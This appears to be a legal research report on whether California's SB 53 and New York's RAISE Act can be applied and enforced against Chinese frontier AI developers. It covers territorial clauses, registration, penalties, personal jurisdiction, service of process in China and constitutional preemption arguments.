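California's legislators also had a model for a territorial clause in an AI law. The digest at the front of SB 53 describes an earlier statute that makes developers document their training data before a generative AI system becomes "publicly available to Californians", but the legislators did not reuse that phrase in SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* infers from the omission that SB 53 may apply outside California. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also notes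 that SB 53 is silent on its territorial reach, but adds that California's courts generally presume that state laws do not apply elsewhere. Cooley's point matters more, because courts use that presumption when a statute is silent.

### The presumption against applying Californian law elsewhere

The leading modern case is *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona trained customers for Oracle, which was then based in California, and sued for unpaid overtime. The California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered the full days they had worked in California. But it refused to apply the state's Unfair Competition Law to overtime they had worked in other states. The court presumes that a statute does not govern events outside California unless the legislature's intention that it should is "clearly expressed or reasonably to be inferred" from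 the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

The instructors countered that Oracle had decided at its Californian headquarters not to pay them overtime. The court replied that the unlawful act is failing to pay for the overtime, not adopting a mistaken pay policy, and nothing showed that the failure to pay had happened in California. In *Oman v. Delta Air Lines* (2020), another employment case, the court asked what kind of connection with California each provision of a statute requires.

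Training a frontier model makes a company a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law doesn't forbid training, and the duties it imposes depend on other events. So the place of training probably isn't decisive, and a court would have to look at each duty separately.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | What triggers it | Does it probably apply to a developer in Hangzhou? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | Every frontier developer | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes, if Californians can get the model |
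| Report a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Discovering the incident | Yes, if the harm is in California; otherwise doubtful |
| Publish and follow a risk framework | Large frontier developers | Being a large frontier developer | Yes for models available in California; doubtful for models used only in China |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments about internal use | Large frontier developers | Assessing risk from the developer's own use of its models | Probably not, if all of that use is abroad |
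| Protect whistleblowers | Every frontier developer | Employing safety staff | Not for staff in China; yes for staff in California |

The transparency report matters most for open-weight models. It is due by the time the developer deploys the model, which the statute defines as making it available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. With a paid API, the developer answers each request from a customer in San Francisco, so it is hard to argue that the deployment happens only in China. With weights, the developer can argue that it only uploaded a file from Hangzhou, and that the Californian who downloaded it brought the model into the state. EU law raises the same problem, and the answer is probably the same. A public offer that Californians can accept at any time, from a company that could have excluded them, looks like supply in California. But a court that followed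 *Sullivan* strictly might require the developer itself to have done something in the state.

To enforce the more doubtful duties, an attorney general would need evidence that the legislature meant to regulate conduct abroad. The statute's findings provide some, because they cite a need to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced AI systems, and those risks do not depend on where a company trained the system. An AI-enabled cyberattack on a Californian hospital could come from a model that its developer never offered in the state. The act also requires courts to construe it liberally, but that instruction is common in Californian statutes and would hardly rebut the presumption by itself.

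The legislative history suggests that lawmakers had Chinese developers in mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis written two days before the session's final vote deadline, lists DeepSeek's R1 among examples of modern frontier models. It also reprints a letter in which three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that the revenue threshold would miss companies like DeepSeek but did not question whether California could regulate a Chinese company. However, the analysis used "frontier model" loosely, since DeepSeek trained R1's base model with about a thirtieth of the compute that the statute requires for a frontier model. The lobbying letter is also weak evidence of what legislators intended.

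Governor Gavin Newsom's remarks are little evidence that SB 53 covers developers abroad. Gluck describes the law as explicitly framed to go beyond state borders, because Newsom presented it as a blueprint for others. But Newsom's hope that other governments would copy SB 53 doesn't imply that SB 53 itself governs conduct in Beijing.

### New York's territorial clause

Under section 1425, as published on the New York State Senate's site, the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Because the clause concerns the model's location, a developer with no presence in New York can fall under the act. The act does not require that a developer "do business in New York", a phrase Morrison Foerster uses as shorthand for the companies its advice addresses.

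The word "developed" will rarely cover a Chinese model. Such a model could count as developed "in part" in New York if the developer rented chips in a data centre there for some of the training, or employed researchers in Manhattan who worked on the model.

The word "deployed" matters more, and New York uses California's definition of "deploy". The definition fits an open-weight release very well, because people who download the weights can copy and modify the model, not just use it as customers of a hosted chatbot do. Both states exclude access that a developer gives mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate the model. A company might try to use this exclusion by calling a public release a preview, but that would probably fail if the licence let anyone run the model commercially from the first day.

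A paid API is the easiest case under this definition. If Moonshot sells access to a law firm in Manhattan, it makes the model available to a third party in New York for use, even if the model runs on chips in Asia. Moonshot also knows it has a customer there, or can find out from the billing address, and can refuse the business.

If a New Yorker downloads the weights, the developer would again argue that it finished deploying the model when it uploaded the file. This argument is weaker than in California because the words "in part" allow for an act that begins in Hangzhou and ends in Albany. New York's highest court has its own presumption against applying state law abroad, which it used in *Global Reinsurance v. Equitas* (2012) to dismiss an antitrust claim about a London insurance market. But a presumption matters less where the legislature has written a territorial clause. A closer case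 is *Goshen v. Mutual Life* (2002), which concerned a consumer-protection section of the General Business Law, the code that now contains the RAISE Act. The court looked at where the company had deceived the customer rather than where it had devised the scheme. On that approach, a court would look at where the user receives the model.

The developer could object that this makes every public upload in the world a deployment in New York, so that the clause limits nothing. But the clause would still exclude models that a company uses only internally outside New York, and services that accept only users with Chinese phone numbers. It would exclude very few open-weight models, however.

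Most Chinese developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, a New York company. A developer that uploads a model makes it available to Hugging Face, which copies it to serve it to others. The company's address would help the attorney general only a little, because the clause depends on where the model is, and a company with an office in Brooklyn may keep its files on rented servers in another state. Evidence that people in New York had downloaded the model would help much more, and Hugging Face would probably have the records.

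"Operating" is potentially the broadest of the three words. If a bank in Manhattan runs a downloaded copy on its own machines, the model is operating in New York. Section 1425 doesn't require the developer to be the operator, so on a literal reading a single copy run there by a stranger could bring the developer under the act, even if its licence excluded New York. A court might well resist that reading, both because the developer could do nothing to avoid being covered and because the Constitution limits state law. The question makes no difference for most open-weight models, since the public upload probably already counts as deployment.

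Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The main question for a foreign developer is whether the law's scope clause covers partial deployment in the state, as New York's does. If it doesn't, the developer could rely on *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), in which the Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's consumer-fraud law applies only if the events of a transaction occur "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. That standard would be hard to meet for a model trained in Beijing and uploaded for the whole world, even with thousands of users in Chicago.

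### American companies that modify the model

If a foreign developer isn't covered, the American statutes mostly don't let a regulator hold an American company responsible for the model instead, though the EU guidelines allow this in some cases.

Suppose a start-up in San Francisco takes a Chinese model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more. The result is a frontier model, because the compute total includes the original training run. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model, and the start-up has used a ten-thousandth of that. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the RAISE Act covers them, which is sensible because a regulator might try to add the two companies' compute together. On the more natural reading, though, the start-up is not a frontier developer,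 and neither is a cloud company that only hosts the weights. The model would then be on sale in California, but no company there would have to publish a transparency report for it.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have covered some smaller models. Cooley explains that the original definition also included models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The legislature removed that part, along with a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026. The distillation rule could have applied to a Chinese laboratory that trained a model with well under 10^26 operations, if the attorney general could prove that the model had learned from an American frontier model.

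### New York's registration rule

Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. California has no equivalent requirement. The statement must give the developer's ownership information, names, principal address, any offices in New York and three contacts who can answer official inquiries. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

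This rule is slightly narrower than the act's general scope. The developer itself must develop, deploy or operate the model, so a copy run by a Manhattan bank would not be enough by itself. The contacts are also less useful to New York than an authorised representative is to the EU, because they don't have to be in the United States and the act does not make them responsible for keeping documents or accepting a lawsuit. A Chinese company could comply with this part of the rule by listing three employees in Beijing.

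A company that fails to file, or files false information and doesn't correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any share of costs it owes. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for any company large enough to have to register.

A regulator that could not reach a Chinese developer might argue that the penalty clause covers an American cloud company offering its model, but a court would probably limit the clause to large frontier developers. The clause applies to "any person" who deploys a "large frontier model" without a current filing, and the act never defines "large frontier model". But the clause refers to a filing "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The narrower reading is also more likely because the clause imposes a penalty.

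The regulator opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported these dates on 18 November but named no company that had registered. Chip Dispatch gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that must register. This early coverage does not identify any foreign developer that has registered.

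The state must publish a list of the companies that file, without their contact details. That list will be the first good evidence of whether any foreign developer accepts that the act applies to it. A missing name will be harder to interpret, because DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, probably have no model above 10^26 operations yet and could stay off the list without breaking the law. If one of them later announced a model above that threshold and had enough revenue to be covered, its absence would be visible to both the attorney general and American customers choosing a supplier.

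### Penalties, and duties that carry none

Both states let the attorney general seek penalties from a large frontier developer for the same four violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making certain false statements about risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the amounts before the March 2026 amendments. California's maximum is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of SB 53.

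Suppose a Chinese developer with revenue of $600 million releases two frontier models in 2027 and ignores both statutes. It publishes no framework and no transparency report for either model, so three documents are missing. If each counts as one violation, California could seek up to $3 million in penalties, and New York could seek up to $7 million, plus $365,000 for a year without registration. The total of about $10.4 million would be 1.7 percent of the company's revenue. It could be higher, since neither statute defines what counts as a single violation, and New York's attorney general might also count the unfiled disclosure statement. It could also be much lower, because both states base the amount on how serious the violation is.

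Neither state's penalty section lets a court order a developer to stop distributing a model. New York's amended text provides only for monetary penalties. Gluck's comparison lists injunctions among New York's remedies, but it relies on another bill, A 9449.

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold faces no civil penalty for failing to publish the basic transparency report, failing to report critical safety incidents, or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The transparency report is easy to write. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A model card can serve as the report if the developer publishes it on its own website, so most Chinese laboratories could meet this requirement by adding a few lines to a document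 they already produce.

Incident reporting is harder for open-weight developers because they can't see what people do with downloaded copies. In California, the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. In New York, it can also run from the day the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which could include facts from a news report.

These duties may still be enforceable through older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law, the statute at issue in *Sullivan*, lets the attorney general sue over any unlawful business practice, seek an injunction and recover up to $2,500 per violation. In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against repeated or persistent illegality in business. Both AI statutes preserve remedies under existing law. A small developer could argue that the legislatures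 chose to reserve penalties for large companies, and that attorneys general should not get around that choice. This argument has some force against a penalty but less against an injunction that only requires the developer to publish its report.

California's whistleblower rules don't depend on revenue either, and employees can enforce them in court without waiting for the attorney general. A Chinese laboratory that had trained a frontier model, even entirely in China, could not punish safety staff it employed at a California research office for telling the attorney general that the company was breaking SB 53.

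## Can a state court hear a case against a developer in China?

Even if California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act covers a Chinese developer, the attorney general has to sue to obtain civil penalties, and the court needs personal jurisdiction, which means legal power over the developer. Without it, a judge would dismiss the case before considering whether the developer had broken the law.

Whether a state court can hear the case depends mostly on how the developer does business. A Chinese company that sells API access to people in California or New York can probably be sued there. Lawyers would disagree most about a laboratory that only uploads free weights, but the court probably couldn't hear a case against it.

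### What due process requires

The limit comes from the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids a state to take anyone's property without due process of law. The modern test dates from *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945). A shoe company in St. Louis had no office in Washington State, but it employed about a dozen salesmen there, who showed samples and sent orders to Missouri. The state demanded unpaid contributions to its unemployment fund. The Supreme Court let the state's courts hear the case because the company had enough contacts with Washington to make the suit fair and the debt arose from the salesmen's work there. A suit under SB 53 would be similar in one respect, since a state would again be enforcing a duty imposed by its own regulations.

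Courts now distinguish general from specific jurisdiction. A court with general jurisdiction can hear any claim against a company, including one about events abroad, but only if the company is "at home" in the state, which normally means it is headquartered or incorporated there. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not at home in any American state, and Alibaba's New York stock listing doesn't make it at home there. A company can also consent to general jurisdiction. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law under which out-of-state companies that register to do business there agree to be sued there over any claim. New York could have attached a similar condition to registration under the RAISE Act, but the disclosure statement the Act requires includes no such consent.

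Specific jurisdiction requires weaker ties but covers fewer claims. In *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the usual three-part test. The defendant must have purposefully directed its activities at the state or chosen to do business there. The claim must arise out of or relate to those activities. Making the defendant answer in that court must also be reasonable. If the plaintiff establishes the first two parts, the defendant must make a "compelling case" that the suit would be unreasonable.

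### Products that other people bring into the state

Much of the law on foreign manufacturers concerns goods that someone else brought into the state, so it is a fair guide to model weights that reach California through Hugging Face.

In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), the US Supreme Court stopped California from hearing a claim against a Japanese maker of tyre valves. A Taiwanese company, Cheng Shin, had used the valves in its tyre tubes and sold some of the tubes in California, where a motorcyclist blamed a tube for his crash. The motorcyclist settled, leaving only Cheng Shin's claim for reimbursement from Asahi. The justices agreed on the result, and nearly all agreed that it would be unreasonable to make Asahi defend that claim in California. But they split four to four on whether Asahi had enough contact with the state. Four thought it was enough that Asahi knew its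 valves regularly ended up there. The other four, led by Justice O'Connor, required something more, such as advertising in California, designing the product for its market or advising customers there.

The fairness argument would help a Chinese developer less than it helped Asahi. California had little interest in which of two Asian companies paid for the accident, but it has an obvious interest in enforcing its own safety law.

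The Supreme Court's *J. McIntyre Machinery, Ltd. v. Nicastro* (2011) is a better precedent for developers. J. McIntyre, an English company, made a metal-shearing machine that injured a worker in New Jersey. It sold machines in the United States through a distributor and attended trade conventions there. But the Court found that the company had done nothing directed at New Jersey. It had no office, property, staff or advertising in the state, and its only contact with New Jersey was that the machine ended up there.

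Only four justices joined the lead opinion, which required a company to target the particular state. Justices Breyer and Alito supplied the deciding votes. Breyer relied on earlier cases in which a single sale was not enough for jurisdiction, and he declined to set a rule for companies that sell to the whole world through a website. A developer with thousands of Californian downloads has a weaker objection to jurisdiction than J. McIntyre had under Breyer's reasoning, but under the lead opinion the number of downloads matters much less than whether the developer sought them.

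*Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) helped plaintiffs who sue out-of-state companies. Ford cars had crashed in Montana and Minnesota, but Ford had first sold them in other states, and later owners had brought them in. Ford argued that its business in Montana and Minnesota had therefore not caused the claims. The Supreme Court held that the claims were still related closely enough to that business for the state courts to hear them, because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states.

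This reasoning matters for a company that both sells access to a model and releases its weights. Suppose Moonshot sells API access to a future frontier model in California, and someone uses a downloaded copy to attack a hospital there. If the attorney general sued Moonshot for failing to report the incident, Moonshot could argue that the attacker never used its API. That argument would probably fail under *Ford*, because Moonshot sells access to the same model in California. The argument would have a better chance if the attacker had used a different model that Moonshot released only as weights.

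Lower courts disagree about how far *Ford* extends. Two men separately sued the Korean battery maker Samsung SDI after their vapes exploded. A federal appeals court found no jurisdiction over the company, but Minnesota's courts found that they had jurisdiction. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case in June 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies 2 Petitions In Exploding Vape Cases Against Battery Makers* (2026), so both rulings stand.

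### Online conduct

*Briskin* concerned Shopify, a Canadian company that processes payments for online shops. A Californian who bought athletic wear on his phone alleged that Shopify had installed tracking cookies on the phone without his consent, compiled a profile of him and sold the data. Shopify conceded that it could tell the phone was in California, but argued that it treated every state alike and so had not aimed its conduct at any of them. The court's earlier decisions supported this argument, but the judges overruled them. They held that an online platform can aim its conduct at a state without favouring that state over others, as long as its contacts there are its own choice and not random or accidental. Thirty states, including California and New York, had urged the court to find jurisdiction.

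The court still requires a plaintiff to show "something more" than a passive website that people in the state can open. It also discussed an earlier case about goods sold through Amazon, in which it had asked whether the sales were part of the defendant's regular business and whether the defendant had some control over where its products went. An API seller meets both conditions because it bills its customers and can refuse them. A developer that uploads weights can restrict downloads only from its own repository.

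Goldman complains in *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?* that the decision leaves basic questions unanswered, including how Shopify could avoid jurisdiction in California and whether targeting everywhere differs from targeting nowhere. In January 2026 the trial court dismissed the claims against Shopify because the plaintiff had not adequately supported his allegations. That doesn't undo the ruling on jurisdiction, since a court must decide whether it can hear a claim before deciding whether the claim succeeds. But Goldman is right that the appeals court relied heavily on allegations that the plaintiff later failed to support.

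*Briskin* may also matter less than its prominence suggests, because California's attorney general would probably sue in state court. A foreign defendant can often move a private suit to federal court because the parties are citizens of different places, but it can't use that ground when the plaintiff is a state. California's courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Briskin*, but they do have to follow the California Supreme Court's decision in a case much closer to an upload of weights.

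In *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002), an industry association sued Matthew Pavlovich, a student in Indiana, in California for misappropriating trade secrets. His website had posted the source code of a program for decrypting DVDs. The California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that California had no jurisdiction over him. Pavlovich knew that the code could harm the state's film industry, but the court held that this was not enough, and his site had only made information available to anyone who looked. A developer that posts free weights could make nearly the same argument. The attorney general would answer that Pavlovich was not running a business and that nobody had shown that any Californian downloaded his code, whereas Californian companies openly build on Chinese models.

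### Why federal claims are easier

The Supreme Court's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) made it easier to sue foreign defendants in American courts, but only under some federal laws. An appeals court had thrown out, for lack of jurisdiction, a $655.5 million judgment that American victims of attacks in Israel had won against the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority. Congress then passed a law that treated both bodies as consenting to such suits if they did certain things, including paying the families of attackers who had died. The Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that the Fifth Amendment, which limits the federal government, allows a more flexible test for jurisdiction than the Fourteenth because federal authority extends across the country and abroad.

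States have no such authority. The Fourteenth Amendment's limits exist partly to stop one state from intruding on the others, and *Fuld* left those limits in place. They would apply to a suit under SB 53 or the RAISE Act even in federal court, because federal courts ordinarily follow the jurisdictional limits of the state where they sit. *Fuld* would matter more if Congress passed its own law on frontier models and specified when foreign developers could be sued.

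The same difference limits the value of a recent ruling against MiniMax. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued over its image and video generator, Hailuo AI, which they accused of copying their characters. The defendants, a Shanghai company and a Singapore company that operated under the MiniMax name, objected that MiniMax was a brand and not a legal entity, according to AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026). In May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld, of the federal court in Los Angeles, refused to dismiss the case.

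Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the judge could count the defendants' contacts with the United States as a whole, because copyright is federal law and no state had general jurisdiction over them. He found that an application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark was enough at that stage. A state attorney general could not use that application, because applying to a federal trademark office in Virginia is not doing business in California. The attorney general would have to rely on other facts from the case, such as Californians' paid subscriptions or the company's paid partnerships with Instagram users.

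Hailuo is also a hosted service, so the ruling doesn't decide whether releasing weights creates jurisdiction. But it shows that a Chinese AI company can contest jurisdiction through American lawyers and still lose. The Singapore company has since answered the complaint and filed two counterclaims against the studios, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases.

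### New York's long-arm statute

A state court also needs a long-arm statute, a state law that gives it jurisdiction over defendants from outside the state. California's extends as far as the Constitution allows, so courts there apply only the constitutional test. New York's is narrower. Under section 302(a)(1) of its Civil Practice Law and Rules, the defendant must transact business in New York or contract to supply goods or services there, and the claim must arise from that business. Another part of the section covers wrongful acts elsewhere that injure people or property in New York, but it fits poorly with a failure to publish a document.

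Paid API access should satisfy section 302(a)(1). In *American Girl v. Zembrka* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York held that a Chinese online seller had transacted business in the state by accepting orders and payment from there, although it never delivered the goods. Jurisdiction is even easier to establish over an AI company with staff in New York. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) lists the contacts that publishers alleged against Perplexity, a Californian AI search company, including marketing in Times Square and employees who worked on its technology in New York. A federal judge in Manhattan rejected Perplexity's objection to jurisdiction.

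If a laboratory only uploads weights, the attorney general would probably argue that the laboratory does business with Hugging Face, a New York company. That argument has some support in *Licci v. Lebanese Canadian Bank* (2012), where New York's highest court held that a foreign bank had transacted business in the state by repeatedly using an account at a New York bank to move a client's money. A laboratory that has published dozens of models through Hugging Face has also used a New York company's service deliberately and repeatedly. But the Lebanese bank's transfers went through New York, while Hugging Face may store the files elsewhere and the laboratory may never have dealt with anyone in the state. The argument is reasonable, but a court could easily reject it.

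### Three kinds of developer

A group with American subsidiaries and cloud customers, such as Alibaba, usually has the most contacts and is the easiest to sue. But courts don't automatically attribute one affiliate's contacts to another, even though the two statutes combine affiliates' revenue. If a company in Hangzhou trains the model and a separate American subsidiary sells access to it, the attorney general must show that the subsidiary acted as the Hangzhou company's agent or that the Hangzhou company used the subsidiary to serve the American market.

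Courts have recently been fairly receptive to claims against foreign parent companies. In January 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear appeals by Audi and Volkswagen, which sought to limit state-court suits over cars they sold through an American distributor (Chiem, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Audi, VW Bid To Limit Calif. Jurisdiction*). The Ninth Circuit revived claims against the Korean parents of Hyundai and Kia because the trial court had not analysed jurisdiction fully enough (Law360, *9th Circ. Says Hyundai, Kia Parent Cos. Can't Slip Theft MDL*). In a federal antitrust case, a judge dismissed claims against the Chinese chemical company Wanhua, then agreed to reconsider (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Personal Jurisdiction in Federal Antitrust Litigation Post-Fuld*). None of these decisions holds that a subsidiary's contacts always count against its parent.

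A company that sells API access directly to Californians is nearly as exposed, and more exposed than a group whose American subsidiary handles every sale. DeepSeek and Moonshot both sell API access themselves, so their contacts with California are their own, and a suit over a model they sell there relates closely to those contacts. Jurisdiction would depend mainly on how much they sell there. Bloomberg Law's *Dish Fails to Establish US Ties to UK Streamer's Alleged Piracy* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a federal court in California found no jurisdiction over a British streaming service that had had only two American subscribers, both briefly. A few hundred paying Californian customers would probably be enough, even if they brought in only a small share of the company's revenue. A developer that refused American customers and blocked their payments could still avoid jurisdiction on this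 ground.

The laboratory that only uploads free weights is the hardest to sue. In California, *Pavlovich* probably protects it unless the attorney general can show that it sought users there. Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Asahi* suggests that evidence of this could include staff who regularly help Californian companies run the model, or advertising at San Francisco developer conferences. English documentation would add little, since people read English everywhere. In New York, the Hugging Face account gives the attorney general a slightly better argument, but the laboratory would still have a good chance of winning.

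The state would argue that developers release free weights for commercial reasons, and that *Ford* doesn't require the defendant to have sold the particular item that caused the harm. The laboratory would reply that *Ford* applies only if a company serves a market in the state, and that posting a file on a public server doesn't serve any particular state's market. The laboratory has the better argument under current precedent. Its argument would be weaker if it made users request access and then approved people it knew to be in California. This gives developers a reason not to screen users for safety, since a developer that learns where its users are becomes easier to sue.

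The attorney general would have an even weaker case if the only copies in the state came from other people's repositories. In December 2025, a gun shop sued by the city of Chicago asked the US Supreme Court to consider a similar question, whether a state can have jurisdiction over a retailer because the retailer could foresee that others would carry its products there (SCOTUSblog, *Westforth Sports, Inc. v. City of Chicago*).

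### Serving papers in China

The attorney general must also give the developer formal notice of the suit, which lawyers call service of process. The 1965 Hague Service Convention governs the delivery of court papers between member countries, including the United States and China. China has objected to service by post, so a plaintiff sends the papers, with a Chinese translation, to the Ministry of Justice in Beijing. The ministry forwards them through the court system to a local court for delivery, then returns a certificate to the plaintiff.

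Serving a developer in China is slow. In the MiniMax case, specialists told the studios that service in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months (Levy, 2025, *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*). The judge had threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed without service, and the studios replied that the deadline doesn't apply to defendants abroad. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a newsletter that draws on chatbot answers and is therefore weak evidence, reports that the defendants' American lawyers then agreed to accept the papers but kept their right to contest jurisdiction. That would explain how the judge ruled on jurisdiction only eight months after the studios sued. California's state courts generally allow three years for service, so the delay alone should not defeat an attorney general's case.

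China could also refuse to serve the papers. The Convention covers only "civil or commercial matters", which it doesn't define, and China might argue that a state's suit for penalties is neither. A member may also reject a request that would infringe its sovereignty or security. China gave this reason when Missouri's attorney general tried to serve a federal suit over the COVID-19 pandemic on the Chinese government and several institutions. China is less likely to refuse a request to serve DeepSeek, a private company, but it may not want an American state to regulate one of its leading AI developers. After China refused in the Missouri case, the judge allowed service by e-mail on some of the defendants, but American judges disagree about whether service by e-mail is lawful when China objects to service by post.

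A plaintiff can sometimes avoid the Convention. In *Rockefeller Technology Investments v. Changzhou SinoType* (2020), an American investment company and a Chinese font company had agreed in writing to arbitrate disputes in California, accept the jurisdiction of its courts and notify each other by courier. When a dispute arose, SinoType ignored the arbitration, and Rockefeller won an award of about $414 million. Rockefeller asked a California court to confirm the award and sent SinoType the papers by FedEx and e-mail. More than a year after the court entered judgment, SinoType objected that Rockefeller had not served the papers under the Convention. The California Supreme Court held that the Convention didn't apply because the parties had waived formal service and chosen their own form of notice.

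This would help a business customer whose contract with Moonshot contained a similar clause. It wouldn't help an attorney general unless Moonshot had agreed to such a clause in an earlier settlement with the state or a sale to it. A developer with an American subsidiary is easier to serve. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the Convention doesn't apply when state law lets a plaintiff complete service on a foreign company by handing the papers to its American subsidiary. California's courts have allowed this for a Japanese motorcycle maker.

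### If the developer never appears

A defendant that receives the court papers and doesn't respond risks a default judgment, in which the court decides the case without hearing its side. In California, a defendant that defaults admits the facts alleged in the complaint, although the plaintiff must still justify the amount it seeks and can't recover more than it requested in the complaint. The attorney general would then not have to prove that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer just below that threshold could lose a case that it would have won by calling one technical witness.

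Default judgments against Chinese defendants can be very large, but they are much harder to collect than to win. In March 2025, a federal judge awarded Missouri more than $24 billion after the Chinese government and the other defendants failed to appear in the state's suit.

After a default, the developer's one remaining defence is to argue, when the state tries to collect, that the judgment is void because the court lacked personal jurisdiction. A laboratory that only uploads weights might reasonably rely on this defence. An API seller would be unwise to do so, because if the challenge failed, the company would normally have lost its chance to argue that the statute didn't cover it. The safer course is to appear in court only to contest jurisdiction, which California allows a defendant to do without accepting the court's power over the rest of the case.

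## Does federal law stop states from regulating foreign models?

Even if a state court has jurisdiction over a Chinese developer and finds that SB 53 or the RAISE Act covers it, the developer can argue that federal law overrides the state statute. Congress has passed no law that expressly overrides either one, so for now the developer has to base this argument on the Constitution.

No court is known to have ruled on whether federal law prevents California or New York from applying its AI statute to foreign developers, but Supreme Court decisions on pork, shipping containers and Holocaust-era insurance give a fair idea of how a court would rule. Most of the objections are weak when a state requires a company to publish a report about a model it offers there. They are stronger when the state regulates conduct entirely outside its borders or requires a company to give its opinion about risk.

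### Conduct outside the state

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Courts infer from this an unwritten limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even when Congress has not legislated. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a Connecticut law that required brewers to charge no more in Connecticut than in neighbouring states. The law in effect controlled beer prices in Massachusetts, and the Court held that a state may not control commerce wholly outside its borders. A developer in Hangzhou could make the same complaint about SB 53's requirement to follow a risk framework, because complying changes how its engineers there test and secure a model.

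*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) greatly weakened that argument. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs that farmers bred in tightly confined stalls, and nearly all the farmers were in other states. Their trade associations argued that states may almost never pass laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. But they conceded that the ban burdened Californian and out-of-state farmers equally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*. The Court rejected the proposed rule and read *Healy* and similar cases as being about purposeful discrimination against out-of-state business, according to the Constitutional Law Reporter (2023). SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't discriminate in that way, since the companies they most obviously cover are American.

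Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, accepts that states can fairly safely regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within the state. It says a law is legally riskier if it regulates development elsewhere and has little effect within the state. The Ninth Circuit, for example, struck down a California law that made sellers pay artists a royalty on sales in other states, and in 2025 another appeals court blocked Minnesota from regulating what drug makers charged wholesalers outside Minnesota.

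The nearest equivalent in SB 53 is the duty to report on internal use of a model, when all of that use takes place in China. California's courts would probably avoid the constitutional question by reading the duty as not applying outside the state.

*Pork Producers* also left open whether other parts of the Constitution limit a state's territorial reach. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* argues that they do, because the states stand on an equal footing and none may govern another. This argument would help a developer in Texas more than one in Hangzhou, because the Constitution protects equal footing only among U.S. states.

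### What is left of Pike balancing

A law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still be unconstitutional under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona required growers to pack cantaloupes in an approved way before sending them out of the state. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeded its local benefit.

In *Pork Producers*, three justices wanted to abandon the *Pike* test, but the other six kept it. The pork associations had estimated that compliance would cost the industry $290 million to $348 million. Four justices thought this wasn't a substantial burden on interstate commerce, because farmers could comply, keep separate herds for California or leave its market. Arnold & Porter's memo treats that part of the opinion as the Court's, but only those four joined it. The four dissenters and Justice Barrett thought the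 associations had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Barrett voted against the associations because she thought a court couldn't weigh that burden against the welfare of pigs. So *Pike* may be a little more useful to developers than the memo suggests.

Developers' supporters argue that AI models differ from pork. According to an essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website, a farmer can build new pens for the Californian market, but no laboratory can afford a separate frontier model for each state. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the broader argument that bills like those in California and New York impose costs across the country that far outweigh their local benefits.

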